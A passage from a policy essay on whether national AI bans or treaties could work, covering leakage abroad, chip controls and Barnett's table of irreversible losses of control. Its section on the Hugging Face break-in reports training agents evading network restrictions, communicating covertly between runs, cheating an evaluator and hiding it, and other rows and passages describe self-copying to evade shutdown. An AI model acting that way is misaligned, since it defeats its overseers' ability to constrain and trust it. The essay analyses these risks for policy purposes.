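But export controls govern what reaches foreigners. The June order stopped people from using two finished models but did not prohibit Anthropic from training others. The president's powers over domestic training are less certain. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and critics objected that even this requirement stretched the law. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A lasting ban on domestic training would probably need Congress.

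### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

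OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave no date for restarting.

Commercial work continued around these pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to resume, so the pauses are poor evidence that they would accept a long halt. The pauses do show that a developer can stop a particular kind of training quickly.

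In the announcement, Sanders accuses the companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind, which is a little harsh given the August pauses. But Anthropic had already weakened its promise in February, so that it would have to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Governments considering a national ban have the same worry about competitors abroad.

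### What leaks across the border

When one country prohibits an activity, it may move to places where it is still legal, which is called leakage. The British government used this argument in September when it rejected an emergency power to shut down AI models. A spokesperson said that blocking models at home "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

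Developers could avoid a national ban by moving abroad. ControlAI's draft covers a project if a substantial part of its technical or organisational work happens in Britain, so researchers in London could not avoid it simply by renting chips in Texas. But it exempts activities carried out wholly abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company could transfer the staff and the work to another country.

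The United States could restrain its own citizens more effectively than the foreign researchers who work there. In October 2022 it barred Americans from supporting advanced chip-making in China without a licence, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies within days. But many top AI researchers at American institutions come from abroad. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, 38 percent of them in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

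Customers would have less reason to switch to foreign models at first if the law let them keep using existing models. They would start to switch once foreign models became clearly better.

### Six months, or much longer

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted advanced AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is close to the average lag of Chinese models, and the estimate holds only if Chinese companies keep their present speed after the Americans stop.

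The more important question is how long the halt would delay a dangerous system that nobody has built yet. Suppose an American company would otherwise build one in *T* months and Chinese companies are *L* months behind. If the halt multiplies the Chinese companies' speed by *s*, one of them would build the system after (*T* + *L*) ÷ *s* months, a delay of (*T* + *L*) ÷ *s* − *T* months. The table uses a lag of six months.

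| Chinese speed after an American halt | Time to match today's American models | Delay if the dangerous system is 1 year away | Delay if it is 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter faster | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| A quarter slower | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Half as fast | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

So the actual figure could be higher or lower than six months. Chinese AI development seems more likely to slow down than speed up, because China is short of chips, and tighter chip controls would slow it further. But investors might move their money to China, or Beijing might see a chance to take the lead and spend heavily. Chinese developers could also depend less on American breakthroughs if existing models can do much of the research. Nobody has good evidence on how large these effects would be.

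The estimate is also based on China being the only rival. American companies with data centres in the Gulf or Europe might try to continue development there, and a ban that let them do so could delay advanced AI by less than six months.

Even if a halt delayed the first dangerous system for a long time, that system would belong to a country that had not joined the halt. This is a strong objection for someone who mainly fears Chinese power, but it matters much less to someone who expects such a system to escape anyone's control and would want the extra time for safety research or negotiations.

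### Which country is doing the banning

The British government's argument is right for Britain but much weaker for the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. An American halt would stop most of the leading developers. The United States could also withhold chips from countries that kept developing advanced AI, though this would hurt Nvidia and encourage those countries to make their own chips.

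The Netherlands and Taiwan have influence through the chip supply chain. A Dutch law against training superintelligence would stop very little, but a Dutch refusal to export ASML's machines could slow chip-making everywhere. The effect would be gradual, because existing machines would keep printing chips and existing chips would keep running. Export refusals also encourage the countries cut off to build their own machines. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer lapse, and Chinese engineers have since built a prototype.

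For a country with no leading developers or essential suppliers, a ban is mainly a promise not to host companies that leave other countries to avoid restrictions. That has some value, since a company leaving California would need somewhere with electricity, chips and a tolerant government. A large group of such countries could also close their markets to companies that broke the ban, but a small country doing this alone would mostly deprive its own citizens of those companies' products.

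### From a national law to a treaty

National bans have led to treaties before. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. In 1986 American producers supported international limits, partly because they feared their own government would otherwise restrict them alone. AI companies subject to a national ban would have the same reason to want their foreign rivals restricted.

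Small countries have done this too. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before other governments agreed on a treaty against them. But Belgium hardly needed the weapon it gave up, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A British ban could likewise start a treaty, but the countries that matter most might stay out again. The letter to Burnham asks him to use next year's G20 presidency to gather "a coalition of the willing".

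An American ban would be more persuasive to other countries because the United States would be giving up more. Critics can answer that it would give away a concession American negotiators could have traded for limits on other countries. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed but secretly expanded its own programme.

A country can keep some bargaining power if its law treats other countries according to what they do. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders proposed in March 2026, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety legislation and restrict chip exports to countries without comparable protections. Foreign governments could regain access to the chips by passing similar laws, much as countries could resume trade in CFCs by joining the ozone treaty.

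A legislature could also pass a ban that took effect only when a named rival adopted an equivalent. The country would then not have to stop alone, and the rival would know exactly what it would get in return. But training would continue while each government waited for the other. ControlAI's draft would instead come into force three months after royal assent, whatever other countries had done.

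## Which losses of control could be reversed

While governments wait for each other to act, they may lose some of what a ban would need, though they could reverse some of these losses later. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. One test of whether it is too late for a ban is therefore whether something it needs has already been lost and cannot be restored.

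In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett lists what governments could lose. He considers the option of restraining AI to be open if governments would "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" once they decided that further development was too dangerous. A government can want that option without favouring a ban today. Barnett assumes that the restrictions would work like the Scher draft, so his list covers threats to a ban based on chips and compute limits. It is less relevant to rules that rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.

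### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 ways of losing it and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Loss | How it could happen | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress continues | Training becomes so efficient that small clusters are enough | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | A new approach needs far less compute, or running a model for longer makes it dangerous | Almost impossible |
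| Someone develops a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases a dangerous model | The weights reach the public or a thief | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | It copies itself to new servers and evades shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Smugglers, stockpiles and military sites hide them | Difficult |
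| Governments lose track of new chips | Chip-making spreads to more factories and countries | Difficult |
| Distributed training improves | Developers can train across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move, or states hide their programmes | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and industries resist limits | Difficult |
| Geopolitics changes | The US and China go to war, or more countries become important | Difficult |
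| Chip monitoring fails | Operators find ways to deceive it | Reversible |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby or use AI to sway opinion | Reversible |
| States refuse verification | They will not let rivals inspect sensitive sites | Reversible |
| Deterrence is too weak | Violators expect no serious consequences | Reversible |

Barnett works for MIRI, which favours a ban, and the ratings are his own judgements. Someone who doubts that any AI model could cause a catastrophe would give little weight to the three rows about releasing or developing dangerous models.

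The losses rated almost impossible to reverse also differ. Nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, but governments could still slow the discovery of the next one. Control is lost gradually in this case, and would be lost completely if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett cites a RAND study of remedies for a dangerous model that had spread by itself, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be enough.

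### How one loss leads to another

Barnett also marks which losses directly cause others and which make others worse. Eight of the other fourteen losses can directly cause the development of a dangerous model, far more than can directly cause any other loss.

A loss he considers reversible can still do permanent damage. Suppose a major power refuses to admit inspectors. Other governments then cannot check whether its laboratories obey the limits on research, so they have less reason to enforce their own, and the limits fail. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute until someone trains a dangerous model on an unmonitored cluster. The major power could still agree to inspections later, but by then everyone would know the new methods and the model might have been copied.

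Untracked chips and better algorithms make each other more dangerous. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about six years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute required for the same capability fell tenfold a year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 23 days.

If the model could do AI research, it would also weaken the research limits. Faster research would reduce the compute needed for the next dangerous model, which could then be trained on an even smaller cluster. Barnett's table shows that these links are possible but gives no probabilities for them.

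### What it would cost to keep the option

Barnett wants governments to find existing stocks of chips and enforce export controls more strictly, but he does not ask them to halt AI development yet. New chips would have to report their location securely to work, and small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres. Governments would allow exports of chip-making machines only to countries likely to accept inspections, and would fund research on how to distinguish training from inference. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main data centres are and how their companies' unreleased models are progressing.

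He calls the costs "relatively small" but gives no figures. His claim is plausible for the reporting duties, since the European Union and California already require something similar. The chip measures could have more serious drawbacks. Renting chips would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies, and participants at the Bridgetown summit asked for regional pools of chips instead. A chip that stops working when it cannot report its location also gives somebody the power to switch it off.

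Doing nothing could also be disruptive. If governments decided to halt development before they had monitoring they trusted, they might have to power down their chips and let rivals' inspectors check that they were off. Barnett considers this a last resort because it would also stop people from using existing AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI systems and later regained it. The company was using hacking tasks to train and test agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and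 Hugging Face's systems, and nobody directed the individual steps.

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, partly through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

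The UN panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). OpenAI failed to constrain its agents but could stop them once it knew what they were doing. If the agents had copied their weights to servers elsewhere, switching off OpenAI's own machines would not have been enough to end the incident. Barnett considers this kind of autonomous spread almost impossible to reverse.

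Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He thinks all three were present. The environment is probably the easiest to fix. According to the brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed. Companies in other industries already know how to improve these.

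The misaligned goal is harder to fix. Making an agent more capable usually helps if it fails for lack of knowledge, but an agent with the wrong goal pursues that goal more effectively as it becomes more capable. The panel worries that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did, a problem that better security around the next test would not solve.

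The brief warns about more capable agents but does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### Whether a dangerous model already exists

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. In August he wrote that existing systems did not meet this definition. Most of the evidence that might change that conclusion concerns hacking and AI research.

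In September Dario Amodei wrote that a group of agents more capable than those in July's Hugging Face attack, but similarly misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This suggests he thought the agents in the July attack did not meet the definition, but developers have built stronger models since then.

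Some AI hacking capabilities are already available to the public. In *AI #193* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, had been able to compromise the Firefox browser. That is a serious capability, though compromising a browser falls far short of a catastrophe.

The evidence on AI research has changed more since August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible.

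METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives higher estimates than Anthropic's public report. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

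There are good reasons to doubt that research speed has doubled. METR's estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may miss slower progress elsewhere. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. A year is also a short time to establish a lasting trend.

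The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that the overall rate of progress had not changed. METR's estimate includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, saying the details could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

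Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. She works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

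METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

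OpenAI has also reported progress towards automated research. In November it gave a model its first "High" rating for self-improvement, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). *2027* identifies the model as Astra 6.2. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, High meant roughly that a model helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, which is well short of replacing the researchers.

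Whether any of these models meets Barnett's definition depends on how much help counts as "substantial" and whether the successors they help build will be dangerous. If a 1.7-fold speed-up is enough, Anthropic's newest internal models meet the first condition. Nobody yet knows whether they meet the second. The part about modification is even harder to apply, because nobody can test every way of changing a model. So nobody has proved that a catastrophically dangerous model exists, but after METR's November findings it would be rash to say that none does.

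If one of the internal models qualifies, governments can no longer verify that every copy is gone, but they could still prevent its release. Anthropic finished training the newest of them in September or October. At the usual lag of four to seven months, an open-weight developer could match it between about January and May 2027. It might take longer, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot access.

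### Acting too early or too late

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. He concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence.

Governments that act early may restrict the wrong thing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

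Some early caution about AI looks excessive in hindsight. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because people might use it to produce spam and false news. By the time OpenAI released the full version, it had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones. The limit Miotti proposed in 2023 would have outlawed DeepSeek-R1, which people have now used for almost two years without a catastrophe.

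Governments that wait will face stronger opposition. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so a ban would soon cost a larger number of ordinary investors money. The UN panel's July report found that effective global governance was still possible but might not remain so, according to UN News' *AI explained*.

There may not be much time left to learn more. According to Way Into AI, the updated forecasts for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about automated AI research, are that AI will beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. These dates deserve some scepticism because they moved later during 2025, then sharply earlier in 2026. But if treaty talks began in January 2027 and went as fast as those on the ABM Treaty, an agreement would take effect around the end of 2029, after all of those dates.

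Collingridge thought governments should prefer decisions they could later correct. Most of Barnett's recommendations fit that advice, since a government that tracked chips for ten years and found no danger could stop tracking them. A ban is harder to correct because lifting it would not recover the time lost on useful products and research. Barnett's argument that points of no return are unknown could also justify almost any restriction at almost any date, so it supports precautions with few drawbacks better than an immediate ban.

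Governments could instead agree now on the evidence that would trigger a ban, such as AI doubling the speed of AI research. This would be difficult. Experts disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold, and most of the evidence is secret. A law could require companies to show this evidence to government inspectors, a precaution Barnett recommends.

### Chips saved up during a pause

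Some opponents of a moratorium argue that it would make AI more dangerous once it was lifted. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods during the moratorium, so developers could train much more capable models as soon as it ended. Sam Altman made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from February 2023. He wrote that developing advanced AI sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power, and make a gradual transition more likely.

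Suppose that without a pause, the largest training runs would use four times as much compute each year, while better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, that would equal a 12-fold increase in compute each year. After a two-year pause, developers could make a 144-fold jump at once, and people would have no chance to find problems in the intermediate models before the much stronger ones arrived.

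Supporters of a pause can reply that the jump would only bring AI to where it would have been anyway, and that the world would have had two years to prepare. Whether that makes the pause worthwhile depends on how people would use the time. Researchers who need to study stronger models to make them safe would learn less during a pause. But governments could use it to set up inspections, and other researchers could work on understanding existing models.

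An agreement could also make the jump smaller by limiting both chip production and research, as the Scher draft would. If the computing power available for one run only doubled during the two years, and training efficiency improved by 50% each year, the jump would be about 4.5-fold instead of 144-fold. Governments could then raise the limit in steps and test the models trained at each step.

Raising the limit in steps works only if governments still control it when the pause ends. If the agreement collapsed, nobody could make developers scale up gradually, and a country that had stockpiled chips before the ban would have a head start. Companies would also keep buying chips during the pause to run existing models, and could later use many of them for training. The objection is therefore strongest against a moratorium with a fixed end date and no limits on chips, because every developer would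 know when to be ready.
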